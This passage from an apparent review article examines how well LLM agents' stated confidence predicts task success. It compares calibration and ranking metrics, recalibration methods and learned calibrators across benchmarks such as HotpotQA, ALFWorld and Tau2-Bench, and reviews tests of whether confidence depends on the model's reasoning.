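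Ranking did not always improve along with calibration. On one of the three benchmarks, the newer Gemini model had less than half the older one's ECE but a lower AUROC (0.587 against 0.694). On another, agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher AUROC than written confidence for three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, written confidence had the higher AUROC (0.895 against 0.865) and the lower ECE (0.036 against 0.132). The advantage of repeated sampling may therefore shrink as models improve. The benchmarks differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so these scores do not show whether memory or reflection would still help such models.

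Small models still give different results. In October 2026, Hathidara reported that before training, a model's step confidences had an AUROC of about 0.52 on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, another text-based environment. ECE was 0.452 on WebShop and 0.586 on TextWorld. Training that rewarded the model for ranking successful attempts above failed ones raised AUROC to 0.728 on WebShop and 0.775 on TextWorld, and cut ECE to 0.185 and 0.100. Adding a reward for spreading the confidences out raised AUROC on WebShop to 0.795 and cut ECE to 0.146. With both rewards, 36.9% of the Webshop steps in the top 10% by confidence belonged to successful attempts, compared with 7.4% of all steps.

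## Measurements on recorded trajectories

Researchers can use recorded trajectories to score several confidence signals against the same outcomes. This avoids a problem with comparing agent designs, where a better Brier score may only reflect a higher success rate. Lin and colleagues used such recordings to find where in an attempt confidence goes wrong, and Raghu and colleagues used them to examine how much the conclusions depend on the choice of score.

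### Confidence at each step on HotpotQA

The first experiment by Lin and colleagues uses 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and has at most six steps to search and submit an answer. At every step it states its confidence in the current action and, separately, its estimate of the probability that its final answer will be right. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and 201 of the 300 attempts took exactly three steps.

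Each step is a checkpoint, which gives 954 forecasts of final success. Their TC-ECE was 0.125. The table breaks these forecasts down by step, with a plus sign marking overconfidence.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Average forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
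| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent is underconfident at first and overconfident later. Over all 954 checkpoints, the average forecast is 0.64 and the success rate is 0.63, so the two errors almost cancel. The calibration error at a step is at least the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate at that step, so at step 4 it is at least 0.278, more than twice the pooled TC-ECE.

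The agent became less confident in long attempts. Its average forecast fell from 0.84 at step 3 to 0.45 at step 6, but the success rate fell further, from 0.68 to 0.13. Only 55 attempts reached step 4, so the size of the error at later steps is uncertain. Across steps 4 to 6, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 0.286, with a 95% interval from 0.144 to 0.415.

The largest calibration error at any single step would have been poor evidence of this drift. Among steps with at least 30 checkpoints, the largest error was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled value. In simulations, this ratio was typically 2.2 even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because small groups inflate the maximum. The 30-checkpoint minimum also excluded steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest.

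Lin and colleagues then recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, which replaces stated values with observed success rates without reversing their order. TC-ECE fell to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but the gap at step 4 barely changed and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew. A single correction for all steps could not have worked, because the average forecast was about 0.63 at both step 2 and step 4, while the success rates were 0.66 and 0.35.

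Grouping checkpoints by the share of the attempt completed changes the result for the start of attempts, making the agent appear overconfident in the first quarter. Only the 55 longest attempts, those with at least four steps, have a checkpoint in that quarter, and about a third of them succeeded. The attempt's final length isn't available to the agent at its first step. The last quarter has a TC-ECE of 0.233, so the late overconfidence appears under both groupings.

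A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly but had a TC-ECE of 0.248, about double that of the older model. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in the trajectory and 0.608 late, although the late figure comes from 13 checkpoints.

### Fifty steps in ALFWorld

HotpotQA attempts are too short to show much about long tasks, so Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 household tasks and succeeded in 51.4%. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7% of 416 attempts. Another 96 Llama attempts were lost because the step-labelling software took too long, which may have removed some unusual situations from the data.

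That software includes a planner that calculates how many actions remain to the goal. An action counts as right if it does not increase this count. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and the observed rate for each of the agent's two confidence estimates.

| Stated number | Qwen, steps 1–10 | Qwen, steps 41–50 | Llama, steps 1–10 | Llama, steps 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of final success | −0.117 | +0.420 | +0.301 | +0.832 |
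| Confidence in the current action | −0.225 | −0.311 | −0.107 | −0.133 |

Late in an attempt, both models were far too optimistic about the task and too pessimistic about their actions. The second result depends partly on the lenient label, which counts every action as right when an agent walks in circles without moving further from its goal. Still, the two confidence scores clearly measure different things. An evaluator who asks only for "your confidence level", as Zhang, Choubey and colleagues do, cannot tell which of the two errors a score reflects.

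### A forecast from the step number alone

A forecaster that uses only the step number is a strong baseline if failed attempts run longer than successful ones. Lin and colleagues fitted one by logistic regression on some attempts and scored it on others. They also tested the product of the agent's action confidences up to each step. Each cell lists TC-ECE, Brier score and AUROC over all checkpoints.

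| Forecast | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125, 0.251, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.300, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.595, 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.028, 0.229, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.196, 0.549 | <0.001, 0.098, 0.498 |
| Product of action confidences | 0.084, 0.226, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.221, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.109, 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046, 0.228, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.168, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.089, 0.768 |

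On HotpotQA, the agent's stated forecast ranked attempts slightly better than the step number did but had a worse Brier score. Neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for the twelve comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated forecast on all three measures for both models, and these differences remained significant after the correction. Failed ALFWorld attempts tend to use all 50 steps, while successful ones end early. Gemini's HotpotQA attempts were so short and uniform that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. Gemini's stated forecast ranked these attempts better than the step number did, but its TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher.

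The AUROC values are calculated across checkpoints from different steps, so a forecast can score well without distinguishing between attempts at the same step. The step-number forecast gives every attempt at step 20 the same probability, so it can't help anyone choose which of two attempts at that step to stop. Its high AUROC comes entirely from ranking early checkpoints above late ones.

The same pooling affects Llama's AUROC of 0.293, which is well below chance. Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to over 0.83 in the last ten, while the attempts still running became less likely to succeed. These two trends alone could bring the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if successful attempts had higher confidence than failed ones at every step. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore this forecast. That is sound advice for a monitor with one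 threshold for the whole task, but their pooled figures do not show whether the forecast helps to compare attempts at the same step.

Llama's recalibrated forecast shows perfect calibration without resolution in practice. Failed attempts contribute more steps, so only 11.0% of its checkpoints belong to successful attempts, although 31.7% of attempts succeed. A constant forecast of 0.11 has the same Brier score as the recalibrated forecast, 0.098. Recalibration had turned the agent's confidence values into a constant, yet TC-ECE ranked the recalibrated forecast first among the four forecasts.

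A baseline must also exclude information that is unavailable at the time of the forecast, such as the final length of the attempt. On HotpotQA, adding this length to the step-number forecast improved its Brier score from 0.228 to 0.204 and its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. Of the attempts that ended after three steps, 77.1% succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the limit.

### How step errors are related

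Lin and colleagues used the planner's labels to test directly whether mistakes tend to occur together. For each step, they measured the correlation between having made no mistake so far and getting that step right. They compared repeated attempts at the same task so that differences in difficulty between tasks would not create a correlation.

The correlation depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. With the lenient label, it was 0.035 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama, and Llama's interval includes zero. This label counts 96% of Llama's steps as right, which leaves few mistakes for estimating a correlation. When a correct step had to be an action that the environment accepts, the correlation was 0.178 for Qwen and 0.267 for Llama. When the step had to make progress towards the goal, it was 0.395 and 0.265.

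Even the weak correlation matters over many steps. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 0.490 chance of no mistake, while the observed rate was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures are 0.139 and 0.274. Both differences are within the theoretical bound, but by step 50 the bound has grown to 0.757, which is too wide to be useful.

A companion experiment separates this effect from overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B answered 600 chains of four unrelated questions, half on grade-school mathematics and half on trivia, with the questions in each chain asked either in one conversation or in separate ones. Step errors were clearly correlated only for mathematics in a single conversation, where the correlation was 0.089 and its interval narrowly excludes zero. The model got all four answers right in 42% of those chains, but multiplying its stated confidences gave an average prediction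 of 84%. Multiplying its actual success rates gave 37.2%. Overconfidence about single answers therefore raised the prediction by 46.8 percentage points, while the correlation raised actual success by 4.8 points. Correcting the step confidences would have mattered far more than modelling the correlation between errors.

The step confidences also gave little warning of mistakes in ALFWorld. Llama's stated confidence in its action averaged 0.844 at its first mistake in an attempt. Its average over all steps was also about 0.84, since about 96% of its steps were right and its confidence was 0.11 to 0.13 too low. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.856 at its first mistake.

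First mistakes came early, about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. In roughly 60% of these attempts, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, measured by the remaining plan. Even so, only 10% of these attempts succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps used to undo the mistakes. That may be right, but harder tasks also produce more mistakes, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

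Attempts could also fail without a mistake. Of Qwen's roughly 249 failed attempts, around 68 contain no step that increased the distance to the goal. In these, the agent ran out of steps before reaching the goal.

### Recalibration and exact certainty on Tau2-Bench

Raghu and colleagues recorded trajectories from one model, Gemma 4 31B, on four benchmarks. On Tau2-Bench they scored 201 finished trajectories, of which 44.3% succeeded, and left out 76 that ended in tool errors or without a clear result. They recalibrated the stated confidences with Platt scaling, fitting the curve on each half of the trajectories and applying it to the other.

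| Measure | As stated | Recalibrated | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| TPS with the logarithmic score | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |
| TPS with the Brier score | −0.543 | −0.243 | −0.247 |

Their text gives the change in AUROC as −0.010, and the rounded values in the table suggest −0.012. Either way the change is small, about 0.3 standard errors, and it occurs only because the two halves have slightly different curves. The logarithmic TPS rose by 5.67 nats (the unit of scores based on natural logarithms), which is about 43 standard errors.

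Most of the 5.67-nat gain from recalibration comes from how the calculation treats a confidence of exactly 1.00. With the limit of 0.999999 that Raghu and colleagues set, a forecast of 1.00 incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats if the trajectory fails. The average penalty can reach 6.35 nats only if forecasts of 1.00 are common. If the other forecasts were all 0.95, forecasts of 1.00 must account for about three quarters of the weight in failed trajectories. With a limit of 0.99, that penalty would be 4.6 nats and the gain from recalibration would be around 1.7 nats.

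The limit also affects the recalibration, because Platt scaling works with log-odds. On that scale, the clipped value of 1.00 is about fifteen times as far from 0.95 as 0.95 is from 0.90. The fitted curves therefore map 0.90 and 0.95 to almost the same value, 0.33 and 0.34, and map 1.00 to 0.47, which is slightly better than average odds.

The Brier version hardly depends on the clipping limit, since 1.00 and 0.999999 have practically the same squared error. Correcting the stated numbers improves it by 0.300, from far below the base-rate forecast to 0.004 above it. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the clipping. The stated numbers were very poor probabilities, and correcting them left a forecast barely more informative than a constant.

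Without using any outcome data, Raghu and colleagues replaced every confidence $x$ with $0.4 + 0.2x$, which moves values between 0.90 and 1.00 to between 0.58 and 0.60 and keeps their order. The average logarithmic penalty for forecasts in the new range would be about 0.73, so here too, moving the numbers away from certainty achieves almost the whole gain. Because the prompt doesn't define "confidence", some values of 1.00 may have referred to the next action.

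### Aggregators on three benchmarks

The same recordings can be used to test the three aggregators with an agent that doesn't reflect on its confidence. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. Each cell gives T-ECE, then AUROC, for the stated confidences.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 84.2% | 0.089, 0.752 | 0.126, 0.717 | 0.306, 0.684 |
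| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 0.409, 0.546 | 0.345, 0.564 | 0.280, 0.557 |
| Tau2-Bench | 44.3% | 0.555, 0.536 | 0.549, 0.628 | 0.511, 0.606 |

The minimum has the lowest T-ECE on the two harder benchmarks and by far the highest on StrategyQA. We would expect this pattern if the minimum only lowers the confidence estimates, which improves calibration for an overconfident agent and worsens it for one that usually succeeds. If the weakest step determined the outcome, the minimum should also rank trajectories best, but it doesn't on any of the three benchmarks.

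The last confidence had high AUROCs in ALFWorld, but it may not rank trajectories as well in other environments. On Tau2-Bench, its AUROC after Platt scaling was 0.534, barely better than chance, although its T-ECE was 0.001. Unlike an ALFWorld agent at its last step, an agent that has just replied to a customer may lack evidence of whether it did what the customer wanted.

### Unfinished attempts on WebShop

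Of 500 attempts on WebShop, only 163 finished. Another 145 hit the limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the software could not read the agent's output. Raghu and colleagues excluded the last group and treated the 145 as censored. The censored attempts were on average three times as long as the finished ones (30 steps against 9.9), but the two groups' average confidence differed by only 0.007.

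The recalibrated confidences had a logarithmic TPS of −0.816 over the finished attempts. Counting the 145 censored attempts as failures raised it to −0.657, a shift of +0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). The shift came from including those attempts with an assumed outcome, not from any change in the agent's behaviour or confidences.

The score rose because the added attempts had a lower log loss than the finished ones. The recalibrated confidences average 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 followed by failure has a log loss of 0.48 nats, compared with an average of 0.82 nats over the finished attempts. Confidences based on the average probability of the generated tokens had a mean of 0.70, and the same change lowered their score by 2.07 nats.

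The shift has little to do with skill, since a constant forecast's score rises by 0.162, slightly more than that of the agent's confidence. The constant's scores imply that about 118 of the 163 finished attempts (72%) succeeded, and that the constant was 0.38, which is 118 out of all 308 attempts. The constant therefore already counts censored attempts as failures, and the recalibrated confidences appear to do the same, since they have the same average. Such a forecast looks far too pessimistic when tested only on the finished attempts, and adding the censored ones removes the mismatch.

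The lead over the constant forecast is more informative than the shift. Including the censored attempts reduced the lead from 0.012 to 0.009 nats. With weights that halve at every step, including them changed it from +0.008 to −0.003 nats, so whether the agent's confidence appeared useful at all depended on the weights.

Counting every censored attempt as a failure is also an approximation. On HotpotQA, Raghu and colleagues restarted attempts that had hit the seven-step limit, up to ten times each. In the 87 attempts with enough usable restarts, the average chance of eventual success was 0.24. About two thirds never succeeded, and 23% succeeded more than half the time. Using these estimates instead of assuming failure lowered the score by 0.105 nats. If WebShop attempts recovered equally often, the shift of +0.159 would shrink to about +0.10.

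### Token probabilities and repeated runs

Gemma's recordings include token probabilities, so Raghu and colleagues could score other signals on the same trajectories. One signal measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the five most likely tokens at each position, with a more even spread meaning lower confidence. On StrategyQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.701 and this signal had 0.598. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had the lower AUROC, at 0.556 compared with 0.596. On Tau2-Bench, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.623 and the best token-based signal had 0.583. After recalibration, no signal on Tau2-Bench or HotpotQA improved the Brier version of TPS by more than 0.004 over the base rate.

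*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* compares confidence signals for five models on Tau2-Bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks and on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, another tool-use benchmark. Each model judges its own work once, from the transcript up to its final action. Its confidence is either the probability it states or the probability it assigns to the token "True".

The study also runs each task three more times and measures how well the runs agree. One measure is the overlap between the kinds of action in two runs. If the first run searched, cancelled an order and replied, and the second only searched and replied, the overlap is two out of three. For another measure, a separate model judges whether two runs reached the same result, without being told whether that result was correct.

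No signal predicted success reliably for every model and task. Agreement between runs was often the best predictor, and self-judgement was the best of those that needed little compute in most settings. How well token probabilities predicted success depended strongly on how they were aggregated. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the probability of the action's text had an AUROC of 0.23 when taken from the first turn and 0.73 when averaged over all turns.

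The rankings in any one setting are weak evidence, since the 95% intervals are typically about ±0.10 and the airline set has only 50 tasks. Three extra runs roughly quadruple the computation. Lin and colleagues also note that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment.

### Calibrators that learn from whole trajectories

An evaluator can train a small model to combine many signals instead of choosing one. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a trajectory. The features describe how much the probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps, their values at the first and last steps, and the trajectory's length. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. One version also drops features that contribute little.

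The table shows ECE, Brier score and AUROC for this reduced version and three simpler signals. Temperature scaling is a correction with one fitted parameter.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probability, last step | The same, temperature-scaled | Learned calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121, 0.196, 0.655 | 0.101, 0.186, 0.699 | 0.071, 0.178, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.140, 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454, 0.523, 0.593 | 0.424, 0.413, 0.614 | 0.139, 0.258, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.213, 0.706 |
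| HLE | 0.656, 0.531, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.561, 0.604 | 0.436, 0.278, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.090, 0.644 |

The ECE comparison unfairly favours the calibrator, because it was trained on labelled trajectories while stated confidence is reported uncorrected. On GPQA, temperature scaling alone achieves most of the reduction in ECE. In its usual form, it can lower high confidences towards 0.5 but not below, which may be why it helps so little on HLE, where success is rare. The AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features help, since rescaling a single signal could not have produced them. On HLE, the AUROC gain over stated confidence is only 0.03. The HLE Brier score of 0.090 is also hard to judge without the success rate, since always predicting the base rate would give the same score for an agent that solves 10% of the questions.

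The calibrator's features can still rank attempts on a new task even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated there. After training on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it had an AUROC of 0.645 on HLE, compared with 0.644 after training on HLE itself. Its ECE on HLE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, because its probabilities no longer matched the success rate.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets, which they present as a possible universal layer for agents. They tested it on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing and tools. Its ECE was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686) were worse. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of tasks, so the general calibrator adds little to a constant forecast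 of the average success rate.

Learning from trajectories doesn't require token probabilities. For the chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the average, minimum, maximum, product and number of the stated confidences. When mathematics questions were asked in separate conversations, the calibration error for whole chains was 0.039 with the regression, compared with 0.528 when the confidences were just multiplied together.

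Such corrections need few labels. On HotpotQA, isotonic regression fitted on 25 labelled trajectories lowered the raw TC-ECE in about three quarters of the trials, and with 200 it almost always did. AUROC did not rise above its original value with any number of labels.

### Comparing results across studies

The studies agree that fitting stated confidence to past outcomes corrects its scale much more easily than its ranking. Lin and colleagues found this with isotonic regression, and Raghu and colleagues with Platt scaling. Zhang, Xiong and Wu's calibrator is consistent with this finding, because it improves ranking by adding information from token probabilities rather than by rescaling the agent's stated confidence. The studies also agree that raw stated confidence is usually too high by the end of an attempt.

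The figures from Lin and colleagues and from Raghu and colleagues are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 in the first study and 0.556 in the second. The first AUROC is calculated over checkpoints, and the second over whole trajectories, with more weight on early steps. The first study's agent searched a small set of articles supplied with each question, while the second's searched a much larger Wikipedia collection. The first study counted 12 unfinished attempts as failures, while the second excluded 458 attempts that reached the step limit from this calculation. The models also differ, so the gap of 0.035 can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

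The two studies that use Tau2-Bench elicit confidence at different points in the conversation. Gemma stated a confidence at every step, based only on the conversation so far, whereas the models in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* judged an almost complete transcript. A higher AUROC in the second study could therefore be due to the later timing rather than a better model.

There is little evidence on long tasks for the strongest models. The 50-step results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on the short HotpotQA questions. Lin and colleagues did not test the calibrator of Zhang, Xiong and Wu on their recorded trajectories, so it is unknown whether that calibrator would beat the step number in ALFWorld.

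## Experiments that test whether confidence follows the reasoning

An agent's stated confidence can match success rates without depending on what happened in the attempt. The agent that gave 0.9 to every attempt at an easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one had a T-ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.9. Yet it would give the same confidence if someone replaced the steps of a successful attempt with those of a failed one. To test whether confidence depends on the reasoning before it, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the confidence changes.

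### Replacing, hiding and doubting the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence follows the reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call the model's output a trajectory, but it is a single reasoning trace with no actions or new observations. The model describes the image, reasons, answers, and then gives a confidence from 0 to 10. Most of the results compare Qwen3-VL, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, with VL-Calibration, the same model after reinforcement learning that trained it to write separate confidences for its perception of the image and its reasoning.

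In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced either the description or the reasoning in the trace with five alternative versions written by another model, and kept the rest. They then measured how much the probabilities of the eleven possible confidence values differed between versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The table shows how often the divergence was at most 0.1, which they treat as practically no change.

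| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The other model was instructed to write a different description or argument that fitted the image and kept the same final answer. Two sound arguments for the same answer should get the same confidence, so a small change in confidence may be correct. The comparison between the two models is also uneven, because Yang and colleagues average the divergences of VL-Calibration's two confidences. If a new image description changed only the visual confidence, as it ideally would, averaging would halve the measured change.

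Confidence that doesn't change with the answer is harder to justify, although two wrong answers may deserve equally low confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) helps distinguish sensitivity to the answer from sensitivity to its correctness in Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model. Replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered its confidence, so confidence did depend on the answer, but whether the answer was correct made little difference.

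In another test, Yang and colleagues hid some or all of the trace from the model when it wrote its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the trace, then rose when they hid all of it. They conclude that the models hardly use their reasoning. But the model still had access to the image, the question and, according to their appendix, the answer, which may be enough to justify high confidence. A trace with random gaps is also unlike the model's normal input.

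*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that such gaps can be misleading. Cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions about whether to intervene, but replacing the removed part with neutral filler of the same length changed more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions closer to the original ones, so the content had some influence beyond the format. Yang and colleagues do not describe a comparable filler control.

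They also tested whether a model's confidence changes when it expresses doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. The team cut each trace just before the phrase and again at the end of the sentence, kept the final answer the same, and compared the confidence at the two cuts. The difference was at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and neither model's confidence fell systematically. One trace with six such phrases ended in a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

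By this measure, the trained model's confidence moved more often than the untrained model's, which is the opposite of the replacement test's result. It is also hard to judge which way confidence should move, since a model that writes "wait" and then catches a mistake may be closer to the right answer than before.

Confidence can also change when the reasoning does not. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the same partial reasoning received a different average confidence depending on the rest of the prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that opening a prompt with criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark raised stated confidence and weakened its association with the model's internal probabilities.

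### The grounding score

Yang and colleagues summarise their tests in a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS). It uses the expected confidence, which weights each possible value by the probability that the model writes it:

$$\mu(C) = \sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c).$$

One version, TGS-self, compares a model's confidence with its own reasoning visible and hidden. The other, TGS-pair, compares a good trace with a copy that contains one error:

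$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr],$$

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{good}}) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{bad}})\bigr].$$

For TGS-pair, a larger model wrote the good traces after seeing the correct answer. The error in the copy is a false detail about the image, a mistake in arithmetic or logic, or a wrong final answer. The test set has 18,295 examples of each type, drawn from ten benchmarks. The table shows averages over these benchmarks.

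| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but TGS-self fell to around zero. Its 95% intervals before and after training do not overlap at either model size, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that TGS-pair fell is weaker because its intervals overlap. On GQA, a separate set of general questions about images, TGS-pair fell much further for the larger model, from 0.145 to 0.011.

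A TGS-pair of 0.059 means that an error lowered confidence by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. That drop is clearly too small when the error is a wrong answer. For the other errors, it is unclear how much confidence should fall, because the final answer in the faulty copy is still correct. A model that can check the answer against the image would be right to remain confident.

Some errors may also be too subtle for the model to detect. The faulty descriptions and arguments typically differ from the good ones in fewer than 2% of their words. When another model was given both versions together, it identified the faulty one in only 72% to 76% of cases. A low TGS-pair can therefore mean either that a model ignored the reasoning or that it processed the reasoning but missed the error.

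### Why training might weaken the link

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. This would also explain the rise in AUROC, as in the opening example, where recognising the hard task was enough. A strictly proper reward does not favour this shortcut, since the model would score better if its confidence also reflected errors in the trace. But difficulty may be easier to learn, because it is the same in every attempt at a question, while mistakes vary between traces.

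The claim that calibration training weakens the link between confidence and reasoning rests mainly on VL-Calibration. Yang and colleagues also tested models trained with two other methods, ConfTuner and RLCR, and report that these methods made confidence somewhat more sensitive to replaced parts of the trace.

Another obstacle is the range of confidence values that a model tends to write before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of these values the model's confidence prior. In the models they studied, the prior was concentrated on a few high values, and reinforcement learning has little effect on values that a model rarely writes.

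They also derive a lower limit on the resulting Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model writes a confidence within $\delta$ of $p$ with probability $m_\delta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-Y)^2] \geq p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m_\delta).$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.3 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while a model that never writes less than 0.9 can do no better than 0.57. So even a model that detects an error in its reasoning must be able to write a low number before its confidence can reflect that error.

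The preliminary training that Wang and colleagues propose widens this range. They sample 50 responses per question and balance the examples, because 61% of the target confidences would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not the reasoning. On eight mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.344 for the original model, 0.145 after reinforcement learning with RLCR, and 0.086 with the preliminary training added. AUROC was 0.719, 0.824 and 0.863 respectively. AUROC rose considerably even without the preliminary training, although Wang and colleagues describe it as failing to rise during reinforcement learning, so a concentrated prior seems to limit learning rather than prevent it.

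Across mathematics benchmarks, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was also higher with the preliminary training (0.963) than without it (0.768). This shows that the model's confidence reflects how hard each benchmark is, which it could estimate from the questions alone. Wang and colleagues did not alter the reasoning, so their results do not show whether the wider range of numbers made confidence depend more on the reasoning.

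### Evidence of an internal signal

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a language model on factual questions with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer with confidence $p$ and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, $y - (p-y)^2$, written out for each case. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating the base rate as the confidence would give a Brier score of 0.230, so training did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

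They also found that the untrained model's internal activations contained information about its errors. A simple detector using these activations flagged about 70% of the answers as probably wrong. Of the flagged answers, 88.9% were wrong, compared with 72.6% of all answers. Of the unflagged answers, 65.3% were right. The model's written confidence reflected little of this information, since 88.5% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5. Training reduced that share to 3.2%.

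Training left the overall structure of the activations almost unchanged at the point where the model writes its confidence. Guo and colleagues infer that the model learned to express an existing signal rather than to build a new one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests such signals more directly, by transplanting activations between questions that a model answered with high and low confidence. In one of its models, the transplants mainly raised low confidences.

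However, an internal signal that predicts errors could come from the question or the answer rather than the reasoning, since the activations reflect all three. The agent in the opening example, for instance, would have a useful signal based on difficulty alone. Guo and colleagues did not change the reasoning to test where the signal came from. They caution that their internal analyses do not prove that the written confidence is the true probability of a right answer.

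They also trained a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The reward was highest for a right answer without a warning and lowest for a wrong answer without one. A small detector then controlled whether a warning triggered a search for more information. After training, 88.2% of wrong answers triggered a search, up from 15.1%. The warnings appeared throughout the responses, not only at the end. A warning at a particular step is easier to check than a single confidence number at the end, because a researcher could correct that step and see whether the warning disappears.

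### Feedback on earlier confidences

Feedback in the prompt can also change a model's confidence without training. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model answers 50 multiple-choice questions and receives a score for each stated confidence. A confidence of 90% earns 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. Each later prompt puts the record of these rounds, including whether the model was overconfident, before the new question and asks the model to think step by step. The table separates the effects of the record and the step-by-step instruction, averaged over four models and three benchmarks.

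| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Scored record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

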